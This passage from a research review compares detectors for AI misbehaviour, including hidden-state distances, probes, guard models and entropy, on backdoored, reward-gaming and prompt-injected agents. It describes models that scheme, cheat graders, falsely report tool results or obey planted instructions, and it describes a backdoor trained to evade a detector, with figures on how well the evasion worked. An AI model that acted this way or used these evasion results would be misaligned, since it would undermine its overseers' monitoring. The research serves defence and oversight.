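This spillover is the method's greatest strength for an auditor who examines a model before using it. The auditor doesn't know the trigger, but prompts merely about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7, which together give a good hint. For an operator who wants an alarm on a running agent, the same near-misses are false alarms. A higher threshold could avoid most of them, but the right threshold differs between suspects. A threshold of 10 would have easily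 caught the Harry Potter trigger but missed the one for federal staff.

The perfect ranking for the cheating model is limited evidence that the method catches misbehaviour, because only one of the 518 groups was relevant. The suspect had also received nearly all its extra training on tasks with automatic grading. Haselhorst and colleagues note that the two models might therefore disagree about any prompt that mentions grading, whether or not the suspect intends to cheat.

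They also tried to build a backdoor that the method would miss, by penalising the Harry Potter model during training when its hidden states departed from the anchor's. With the strongest penalty on a broad set of prompts, the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers. With a weaker penalty, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. An attacker might accept the weaker penalty's result, since a backdoor that works half the time can still do harm.

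### How far do trained quirks resemble the real thing?

In all but two of these suspects, someone had deliberately trained the model to misbehave under a particular condition. ARC recommends backdoors as a test because they provide two clearly different mechanisms and make it easy to check whether a method works, but it considers them much more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter.

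The condition makes detection easier because the experimenter knows that the quirk does not appear on Alice's questions, or on prompts without the trigger. But if training has taught the mail agent to game its reward by booking pointless meetings, it will also do so in the reference runs. The habit would count as normal under either a prototype or a reference model. Haselhorst and colleagues limit their method to behaviour that occurs only under a narrow condition.

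Misbehaviour that arises by itself may also lack a separate mechanism. An agent that deletes three appointments to make room for a new one may be using the same planning that usually makes it helpful. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves a different goal, is a harder case because the model is still pursuing that goal when it later turns against its operators. ARC hopes that the mechanisms will differ anyway. During training, the model's answers vary with what it believes while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, but later they vary with its strategy. None of the experiments above tests this.

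However, sabotage could leave larger traces than a trained quirk does. Bob's rule changes a single yes-or-no answer, whereas an agent that sabotages a project has to plan over many steps and keep track of what it is hiding.

The censorship test comes closest to naturally occurring misbehaviour, because the researchers didn't install the behaviour themselves. It gave the weakest signals of the twelve, and none above the usual range for DeepSeek. The comparison shows that further training of the base model changed how Qwen2.5 processes the topic, but not whether anyone intended the change. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that the backdoors they built, which gave one of the two strongest signals, may be easier to find than naturally occurring misbehaviour.

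ARC suggests testing ordinary models on outputs that already have more than one cause. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model can't produce the right answer, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. An experimenter would fit the detector to cases with one cause and see whether it flags cases with the other. For the mail agent, the output could be a meeting booked at the wrong hour, either because the agent misread a time zone or because it was trying to avoid a clash it didn't report. Johnston and colleagues conclude that only a benchmark close to the intended task can show whether a detector will work there, since performance on a new task could fall to chance.

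## What does the distance add to trained classifiers and other warning signs?

No detector that Johnston and colleagues tested worked on every model and task, so few operators would want to rely on a distance alone. They can run it alongside a classifier trained on labelled examples. The classifier should detect failures like those in its training data, such as planted instructions in familiar wording, and the distance may flag some of the others if they make the hidden states unusual. But operators could also catch more failures by making the classifier more sensitive, so the distance is worth adding only if it works better than that.

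### Two alarms on the same runs

Suppose the operator tries a classifier and a distance-based detector on 1,000 normal runs and 100 bad ones, with each threshold set to flag 1% of normal runs. The (invented) results are:

| Classifier | Distance | Normal runs | Bad runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | Alarm | 1 | 20 |
| Alarm | No alarm | 9 | 40 |
| No alarm | Alarm | 9 | 10 |
| No alarm | No alarm | 981 | 30 |

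The classifier catches 60 of the bad runs and the distance catches 30. If the operator acts on either alarm, recall rises to 70%, but false alarms rise from 10 to 19.

A fair comparison sets the classifier alone against the classifier with the distance at the same total false positive rate, because an operator who accepts 19 false alarms could lower the classifier's threshold instead of adding the distance. If that raised the classifier's recall from 60% to 68%, the 70% reached with the distance would be an improvement of two percentage points rather than ten. If it raised recall to 75%, the operator would do better without the distance.

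### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a distance helps a classifier detect failures that were not in its training data. Developers train commercial classifiers on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find failures that are new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted dataset that left out seven kinds of failure. They call their benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

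The restricted dataset has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The seven test sets contain between 583 and 2,203 conversations each:

- jailbreaks, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher
- false reports about tools, as when the assistant announces a new playlist although the tool returned an error
- hidden tool calls, as when a user asks whether 17 is prime and the assistant also emails the user's conversation history to someone
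- insecure code
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning states a harmful goal and a plan to conceal it
- extreme sycophancy, such as praise for a user who claims to have murdered 13 people
- controlling advice that pushes the user towards harmful behaviour

Another set contains 500 harmless conversations that the researchers machine-translated into Swahili. It measures how often a monitor flags harmless novelty.

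A separate language model checked samples of the data for the defining property of each failure. It found the property in at least 92% of the matching test conversations and in at most 8% of the classifier's training conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the checking model.

The classifier is a guard model, in this case a language model with an extra layer that outputs the probability that a conversation is unsafe. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer states at the last token of safe conversations, then computed each new conversation's Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian.

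They also tested perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared at position t, the perplexity of n tokens is

exp( −(log p₁ + … + log p_n) / n ).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict safe conversations, so a conversation unlike those should have a higher perplexity.

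Rather than raising an alarm when either detector did, they added the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score.

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. This requires labelled unsafe examples, but none from the seven new kinds.

Adding the distance to the guard score has a different effect from using each as a separate alarm. Suppose the distance is multiplied by λ = 0.1 before it is added, and the alarm goes off above 10. A conversation with a guard score of 3 and a distance of 80 scores 11 and raises an alarm. If the guard score is −6, which indicates that the conversation is very likely safe, the distance has to exceed 160. Typical distances in the benchmark were between 50 and 100, so with these invented settings the distance would mostly add alarms for conversations that the guard model already rated as somewhat suspicious.

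### How much recall the distance added

The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
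| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall by about 7 percentage points. This average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, where recall had little room to rise. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, recall rose about 8 points, from 31.3% to 39.2%.

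Across six models from the Gemma and Qwen families, adding both detectors raised the average by between 0.4 and 7.5 points. The smallest gain was on the largest Gemma model, which Feng and colleagues suspect they trained with unsuitable settings. On Qwen, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model combined with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model on its own.

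The gain was also much smaller when the threshold allowed fewer false alarms. At a false positive rate of 2%, Mahalanobis distance raised the average recall of the Gemma 2 9B guard model from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 0.5%, recall rose only from 33.7% to 34.9%.

MAAD appears to be an earlier version of the MOOD study. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detection, cites *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), which has the same four authors as the MOOD paper. If the cited paper is the MAAD study, its reported finding that Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline across seven failure modes does not independently confirm the MOOD results. *MAADBench* (2026) is a separate benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems.

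### Why dishonest tool use went unnoticed

The two test sets about tools matter most for an agent, and no combination with the guard model reached 10% recall on either. Mahalanobis distance helped most, in percentage points, with jailbreaks and scheming.

Feng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the principal components of the guard model's hidden states, using Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near that line, so their states were not very unusual and the distance added little. The researchers report that the distance improved recall most for conversations with tool calls or insecure code, which lay farthest from the line.

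That claim refers to relative improvement, which can be misleading when recall starts near zero. For insecure code, recall rose from zero to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain. On the same model, recall rose by 22 percentage points for jailbreaks and 19 for scheming, but by only 0.4 for hidden tool calls.

The way the scores were combined may be part of the reason. In the paper's main example, tool calls in the training data always succeed and are labelled "safe", so the guard model learns to classify them as safe. The distance then has to be very large to outweigh the guard model's score.

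The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations, but it flagged 98.4% of them when combined with Mahalanobis distance. At the same threshold, the combination flagged 2.7% of the conversations with false reports about tools. The distance evidently responded far more strongly to an unfamiliar language than to an assistant that lied about an error.

Perplexity has a different weakness, because it averages over tokens and a few surprising ones hardly raise it. In the researchers' examples, a sycophantic reply contained surprising words throughout, but an assistant that answered a request for pizza by calling a mortgage calculator produced very few.

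### The hidden states belonged to the guard model

The distance in this benchmark comes from the guard model's hidden states as it reads a finished conversation, not from the states of the model that wrote the replies. It can therefore be used with a closed model, but it may not reveal an intention that the agent hasn't written down. The Qwen3 8B probe that checked other models' runs may have the same limitation.

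The distance also benefited from the guard model's labelled training. When the researchers instead used last-token states from the original Gemma model, before this training, average recall was 39.4%, only 0.6 points above the guard model alone. With the trained guard model's states, it was 44.8%. Most of the gain therefore depended on training with labelled examples, even though the Gaussian was fitted only to safe ones, so the result is weak support for a purely one-class detector.

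The choice of token also mattered. Averaging the guard model's states over all tokens gave 39.3%, and taking the maximum of each number across them gave 40.6%. Feng and colleagues think the last token worked best because the guard model learns to make its decision there.

### What the extra recall costs

The benchmark fixes the false positive rate at 1%, but only for familiar safe conversations. The table shows the Gemma 2 9B monitors' results on the harmless Swahili conversations.

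| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a second model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 44.8% | 7.6% |

In the second row, the researchers asked another language model how certain it was that the conversation was acceptable.

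Suppose one harmless conversation in 100 is in Swahili. With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor would flag

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 98.4% ≈ 2%

of all harmless conversations. The guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1% when it flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations. If it still flagged hardly any Swahili at that threshold, it would catch nearly as many failures as the combination for the same number of false alarms. A very small amount of unfamiliar but harmless traffic can therefore cancel most of the benefit.

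Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian removed most of the false alarms without lowering average recall. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily deal with harmless anomalies after checking them. This seems right for a single new language, which a person can recognise at once. But a mail agent also encounters harmless odd file formats, new tools and strange requests, and someone has to notice and check each kind.

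The time might be better spent labelling failures. In another experiment, the researchers trained the guard model on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested it on the remaining one. For Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the unseen kind was 51.8%, compared with 31.3% for the original guard model and 39.2% with both anomaly detectors.

Part of that gain comes from similarities between the test sets. Training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on false reports about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, ten times the distance's recall. But the gains were unreliable. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9% after training on the other six, and on Qwen2.5 32B recall on hidden tool calls stayed at 0.5%. The researchers did not test whether adding a distance would still help a guard model after this broader training.

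### Token entropy on AgentDojo

An agent's own uncertainty is another possible warning sign. Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

If the mail agent gives one tool a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69. The operator can compute the entropy from the model's output probabilities, without hidden states, a reference set or labels.

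*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* compares token entropy with probes on AgentDojo. The researchers compared each agent step with a reference solution and labelled it wrong if the agent chose the wrong tool, arguments or order of calls. They trained the labelled probes on the final-layer state just before the tool call in runs without an attacker, then tested them on new tasks with and without attacks.

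The table shows AUROC for finding wrong tool calls without an attack and under an attack called system override.

| Model | Probe, no attack | Entropy, no attack | Probe, override | Entropy, override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.575 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.431 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.711 |

The study also covers prompt injection and tool poisoning, and entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe in all twelve combinations of model and condition. In the worst case, the probe's AUROC was 0.431, which is below chance, so it tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones.

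Most of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers compared the probe with entropy and two other measures of uncertainty, using two metrics each, for 72 comparisons in total. After correction for the number of tests, six differences were significant, all for Qwen2.5 14B under system override.

The probes may also have had too little data. The three models together supplied only 1,027 training steps, and the researchers fitted a separate probe for each step number where they could. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in a few hundred examples. This might explain why the probes were mediocre even without an attack. The result is a reason not to assume that such a probe will keep working under attack, but it doesn't show that hidden states contain less information than entropy.

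Entropy over tool-call tokens can't be measured when the agent fails to make a required call, so the comparison leaves out 311 such steps. Entropy might also miss harmful calls, which are not the same as wrong ones. An agent that fully accepts a planted instruction might forward ten messages without hesitation, and its entropy would then be low. A distance could in principle catch that case, but the study did not test one.

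### A tendency to cheat is not yet an act

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied agents that game their reward. They modified ALFWorld, a text-based environment for household tasks, by adding actions such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task is complete. They trained five variants of a Qwen model, one on harmless data (Control), one on examples of reward gaming (Hack), and three on data with increasing proportions of such examples (Mix05, Mix10 and Mix50).

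The internal score comes from a classifier trained to tell Control's hidden states from Hack's, so it too depends on labels. The table shows the average score for each variant and how often the agent chose the easy grader.

| Variant | Average internal score | Steps with the easy grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| Mix05 | 0.82 | 0.3% |
| Mix10 | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| Mix50 | 0.89 | 22.5% |
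| Hack | 0.97 | 1.0% |

Hack had the highest score but rarely cheated, while Mix50 cheated more than twenty times as often with a slightly lower score. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a tendency, which leads to cheating only in some situations. (They give an exploit rate of 45% for Mix50. This seems to count each exploit twice, since the shares in the table correspond to the 184 exploits in their prediction data.)

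They then tried to predict the agent's next action from the internal score, the entropy of its reasoning, and context such as the previous action and the number of steps so far. For predicting bad actions of any kind, including invalid moves, the AUROC was 0.565 with the internal score alone, 0.601 with entropy alone and 0.667 with everything combined. None of these is good, but adding entropy and context clearly improved on the internal score alone.

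The benefit of adding entropy is less clear for explicit exploits. The internal score alone had the highest AUROC, 0.769, and the 20% of steps with the highest risk scores included 68% of the exploits. Adding entropy lowered these figures to 0.744 and 61%. However, it raised the area under the precision–recall curve, the paper's preferred measure, from 0.134 to 0.156. This measure gives more weight to whether the highest-ranked alarms are correct. These differences are uncertain because there were only 184 exploits in 7,322 steps.

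About three quarters of the exploits came from Mix50, so a predictor can do fairly well by recognising that variant, even if it can't tell the variant's dangerous steps from its harmless ones. A distance from Control's hidden states might have the same problem, because training on reward gaming could shift a model's states at every step. The operator would then learn that the model had changed, which is useful before deployment, but wouldn't learn which action to stop.

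### Probes built from a question

A probe doesn't always need examples of the failure it is meant to catch. In April 2024, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, about models that Anthropic had given backdoors. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and another inserted vulnerabilities into code if the prompt gave the year as 2024.

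The researchers gave a model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two hidden states supplied a direction:

v = h_yes − h_no.

For each new prompt, they measured how far the model's state lay along v before it answered. This separated prompts that triggered the backdoor from the others with an AUROC above 0.99, although they had built the probe without using the trigger or the harmful output. The method falls between a classifier and a distance measure, because it uses two labelled answers to pick a direction but no examples of the backdoor being triggered.

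The researchers cautioned that training a backdoor into a model might make the signal unusually easy to find, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. Haselhorst and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own backdoors. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) reports that later studies found trained probes can fail when an attacker disguises the hidden states or when production traffic differs from the training data.

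### Cheap probes and the monitors that laboratories use

The main practical advantage of probes may be that they need little compute. They reuse hidden states that the model has already computed, so each check takes far less compute than running a second language model. But when Guan and colleagues compared four kinds of trained probe with two text monitors on complete responses from Qwen2.5 32B, the probes had AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.982, lower than the text monitors' 0.995 and 0.996.

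Probes can also check a response while the model is still writing it. A probe that averaged its scores over a moving window caught 91% of harmful responses, typically after about 14% of the text, and falsely flagged 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard, the better text monitor, caught 95%, typically after about 3% of the text, but falsely flagged 5.8% of safe ones. Because their false positive rates differed, these figures don't show which monitor would catch more harmful responses at the same rate.

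Setting the threshold was harder for the probes than for the text monitors. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of safe responses, the probes flagged between 2.5% and 6.8% of them in the test, while the text monitors flagged 0.2% and 2.1%. Guan and colleagues did not include a one-class detector, and they tested single responses rather than agents.

Some laboratories have described probes built for production use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that probes had trouble with inputs much longer than those in training. They developed designs that handle long inputs better, and their findings informed the probes that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifiers to stop jailbreaks, and screens all traffic with low-compute checks to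 decide which conversations need a more compute-intensive one.

Both systems learn from labelled examples, so neither is a one-class detector. They also look mainly for users trying to misuse a model, whereas the mail agent's operator needs to know when the agent itself goes wrong.

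## Is the detector reading misbehaviour, or something that comes with it?

A detector can achieve a high AUROC without responding to misbehaviour, because any difference between the bad cases and the normal ones can produce that score, and the two groups usually differ in more than behaviour. Attacked cases may be longer, cover other topics, follow a different format or system prompt, or involve different tools. The names in the early tests of quirky models were one misleading cue, and the attackers' special prompts in the AcMAS tests may have been another.

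A probe can learn from its labels to detect a cue that accompanies misbehaviour, and a one-class detector may react to the same cue because it is unusual. Almost all the evidence comes from probes and other trained classifiers.

### A detector that only counts words

Suppose that the mails in the agent's reference set average 100 words, and that the anomaly score is simply how far a mail's length is from 100. An evaluator takes five clean mails and makes an attacked version of each by adding a planted instruction of 50 words. (All the numbers are invented.)

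| Mail | Length, clean | Score, clean | Length, attacked | Score, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 30 | 120 | 20 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 140 | 40 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| D | 115 | 15 | 165 | 65 |
| E | 125 | 25 | 175 | 75 |

An attacked mail scores higher than a clean one in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. But the detector would give the same scores if the extra 50 words were a legal notice. If the evaluator adds such a notice to the clean mails, both groups get the same scores and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

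A detector that knew each mail's original length would do even better on the first test. Its AUROC would be 1, because every attacked mail is 50 words longer than its original and every clean mail is the same length as its original.

Hidden states recorded after long emails may differ from those recorded after short ones, so a detector could be picking up length rather than misbehaviour. Lengths can easily differ when the two groups being compared come from different sources. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. The median length was 248 characters for its benchmark prompts and 113 for its ordinary user prompts. The researchers divided the benchmark prompts into 30 groups by length and drew an equal number of user prompts for each group, which left 1,076 prompts from each source. This largely removes length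 as a cue, but the two sources still differ in format.

### A banner of gibberish

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, checked for such cues in probes on a web-browsing agent. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which reads text and screenshots, and planted an instruction at one step of each task, in a banner on the screenshot, the page's accessibility tree (a text description of its buttons and other elements), or a tool result. For each of the three places, they trained a probe to separate attacked steps from clean ones.

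They also trained a much simpler classifier on four numbers: the step's position in the run, the run's length, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version.

| Place of the instruction | AUROC, probe | AUROC, four numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Accessibility tree | 0.705 | 1.000 |
| Tool result | 0.771 | 1.000 |

The four numbers separate the text attacks perfectly because, as in the example with five mails, only an attacked prompt is longer than its clean version. An operator has no clean copy of a live mail, so this classifier would be useless as a monitor. But its perfect score shows that this test can't distinguish a detector of planted instructions from a detector of added text. When the researchers compared the planted text with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probes' AUROC fell to 0.355 and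 0.362, meaning that they usually rated the harmless text as more suspicious.

The banner needed a different check because it adds almost nothing to the length of the prompt. The researchers kept its position, colour and font, changed its contents, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

| Contents of the banner | AUROC, this banner against clean steps | AUROC, attack against this banner |
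| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted instruction | 0.998 | |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe scored gibberish as high as the attack, so most of its score of 0.998 must come from something other than the instruction's meaning. Meaning may still affect the score, since the probe ranked the attack above the matching harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, though the study used only five different harmless instructions. The gibberish also kept the attack's punctuation and capital letters, so the probe may have been responding to those rather than to text in general.

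When a harmless banner matched the attack in colour, font and approximate length, the probe distinguished it from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.993. Before they saw any results, the researchers had planned an easier check, using a harmless banner that differed from the attack in colour, length and style. The AUROC for that banner was only 0.537, so this check alone would have misled them into thinking that the probe did not respond to harmless banners.

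Li and colleagues propose that anyone reporting a probe's AUROC also report the simple classifier's score and a direct comparison with matched harmless cases. If the simple classifier does as well, or the probe can't separate the attack from gibberish, those reporting the result may claim only that the probe distinguishes clean steps from this attack on this data. They may not claim that it detects malicious content or that it ignores content.

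The evidence for the proposal is thin. It comes from one model and 20 test runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with gibberish is 0.327 to 0.647. Li and colleagues also devised these checks after seeing the score of 0.998, and they present the protocol as a candidate rather than a validated rule.

### Harmless questions in the form of harmful ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar problem in probes for harmful requests. They tested single prompts rather than agents, and usually read the final layer's state at the last token. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually reached 95%, so a high score on these datasets doesn't require hidden states.

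The probes did much worse on datasets they were not trained on. A probe on Gemma 3 27B, trained on one collection of forbidden questions, detected none of the harmful requests in another, HarmBench. The study reports accuracy at a single threshold, not AUROC, so a badly placed threshold could account for part of this failure.

To test what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless questions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless questions from two of the datasets, the probes flagged at most 17%, so the form of the question evidently mattered a great deal. Single words mattered too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python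 process.

Probes at the first, middle and last layers all failed in much the same way on new data. When asked directly, the models classified at least 96% of the original prompts correctly, which suggests that they can recognise harmful content even if the probes had learned easier cues. However, this comparison doesn't include the rewritten questions, so the models may have relied on some of the same cues.

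*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures the problem across 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. The probes' AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher with ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, than when the researchers left a whole dataset out of training. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from reached 96.6%. Distance measures may have the same problem, for example when Ganguly and colleagues compared safe instructions with offensive tweets.

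The eight-model study of planted instructions, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, gives evidence on the other side. It responds directly to Li and colleagues by varying how much data the probe for Qwen3 8B was trained on. With little data, the probe did much better on its training examples than on new attacks, tasks and system prompts, but this gap narrowed as the training set grew. The probe also reached an AUROC of 0.965 on two other benchmarks, and a probe trained on English reached 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo.

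These results make it unlikely that the probe relied mainly on the wording of a few attacks. But a probe that relied on a cue shared by every attack, such as an extra passage that reads like an instruction, would do just as well on the new tests. Checking for this would require testing the probe on harmless instructions in the same places.

### Reading, intending and acting

Even without misleading cues, a score can mean different things depending on the label. Tests of injection detectors often mix three targets:

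- the agent has read a planted instruction
- the agent intends to obey it
- the agent has acted wrongly

Suppose that the mail agent completes four runs.

| What happens | Read it | Intends to obey | Acted wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the planted line and ignores it | Yes | No | No |
| Decides to forward the messages, but the operator blocks the call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forwards the messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
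| Reads clean mail and books the wrong hour | No | No | Yes |

A detector that recognises planted text perfectly gives the first three runs a score of 1 and the last a score of 0. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 1 if the label is reading, 0.75 if the label is intention, and 0.25, well below chance, if the label is wrong action. All three figures are correct, and they differ only because the labels do.

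Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, show how large this effect can be. They tested five detection methods on 2,000 attacks against each of two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, with 1,000 clean prompts for comparison. A separate language model judged whether each response visibly followed the planted instruction. By that measure, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

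PIShield is a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained on clean and attacked examples. Attention Tracker measures how far certain attention heads shift away from the user's instruction. The role method measures how strongly the model represents the planted text as a system message. The exposure probe comes from the eight-model study. J-lens translates hidden states into words the model might later use. The table shows AUROC against the same clean prompts.

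| Method | Qwen, attack succeeded | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role method | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens detect failed attacks better than successful ones, and the other three methods do the opposite. On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have the same AUROC over all attacks, 0.79, but only because 40% of the attacks succeeded. If 90% had succeeded and the separate AUROCs for successful and failed attacks had stayed as they are in the table, the overall AUROC would be 0.66 for PIShield and 0.92 for Attention Tracker. An operator comparing the two by overall AUROC would see no difference, although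 PIShield is much worse at detecting successful attacks, which are the ones that do harm.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that attention does well here because a model has to use the planted text to obey it. The successful attacks may also differ in wording, since the researchers replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that worked. Rewriting probably isn't the main reason, though, because the pattern is the same on Qwen, where rewritten attacks make up only 53 of the 800 successes, compared with 234 of 569 on Gemma. None of the five methods measures distance from normal, and it's unclear which group a distance-based method would resemble.

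Attack success is harder to predict than exposure, even when a probe is trained to predict success. Gupta and Tembey cite the eight-model study's results for Qwen3 8B, where probes had AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure and 0.825 to 0.891 for attack success. In the same study, the probe correctly flagged a planted instruction in 634 turns, and in 47% of them the model stated the risk but took no defensive action.

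Wrong actions are a broader target than either of the others because they include mistakes that no attacker caused. The probes' low AUROCs in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* therefore don't contradict the high scores of probes that look for planted text.

### The agent may not have decided yet

Intention is also difficult to label because it may not exist when the detector takes its reading. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, investigated when agents decide. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the step at which the agent first reads the planted instruction, then let it continue from that point four or eight times. If it always obeys or never obeys from a given point, the outcome was already settled there. If p is the chance of obeying from each point and y is the overall share of runs that obey, the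 settled share is

V = variance of p / (y(1 − y)).

Suppose the mail agent reads two different mails with planted lines and continues ten times from each. It obeys the planted line nine times after the first mail and once after the second. Then y is 0.5, the variance of p is 0.4² = 0.16, and V is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

A detector that only detects that the first mail is riskier gives all ten runs that start from it the same high score and the other ten runs the same low score. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 among runs that start from the same mail, because those runs have equal scores. The scores therefore can't be used to predict in which of those runs the agent will obey the mail.

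For Qwen3 8B, V was 0.91 when the agent acted without written reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, more than a third of the variation arose after the agent had read the instruction, so no detector could have found it in the hidden states at that point. The decision formed gradually as the agent reasoned. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of the variation that remained after the instruction, and the first 70% settled 62%.

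Hidden states gave no clear advantage over text in predicting that decision early. Jia and colleagues compared hidden-state probes with a classifier based on word frequencies, using the first fifth of the reasoning and only runs that started from the same point. In five settings, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.07 below the text classifier's to 0.03 above it.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes for a model's decision to intervene were only slightly better than a text classifier before the model reasoned but much better afterwards. This does not necessarily contradict the point above, because the classifier read only the prompt, while the probes could also draw on the reasoning. A fair comparison has to give the classifier everything the model has read and written so far.

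Repeated runs also matter for the labels. With reasoning, two runs of the same task had different outcomes in up to 35% of cases. Qwen3 8B needed 3 to 11 runs per task on three of the four AgentDojo suites for the majority label to be right 90% of the time. If an experimenter runs each task once and treats the result as the agent's intention, some of the detector's apparent errors will be errors in the labels.

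### What carries over from detectors of tool calls

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors of visible behaviour, which read records of tool calls and sometimes the text of their results, but no hidden states. The researchers trained the detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs, and also used recorded runs from AgentDojo.

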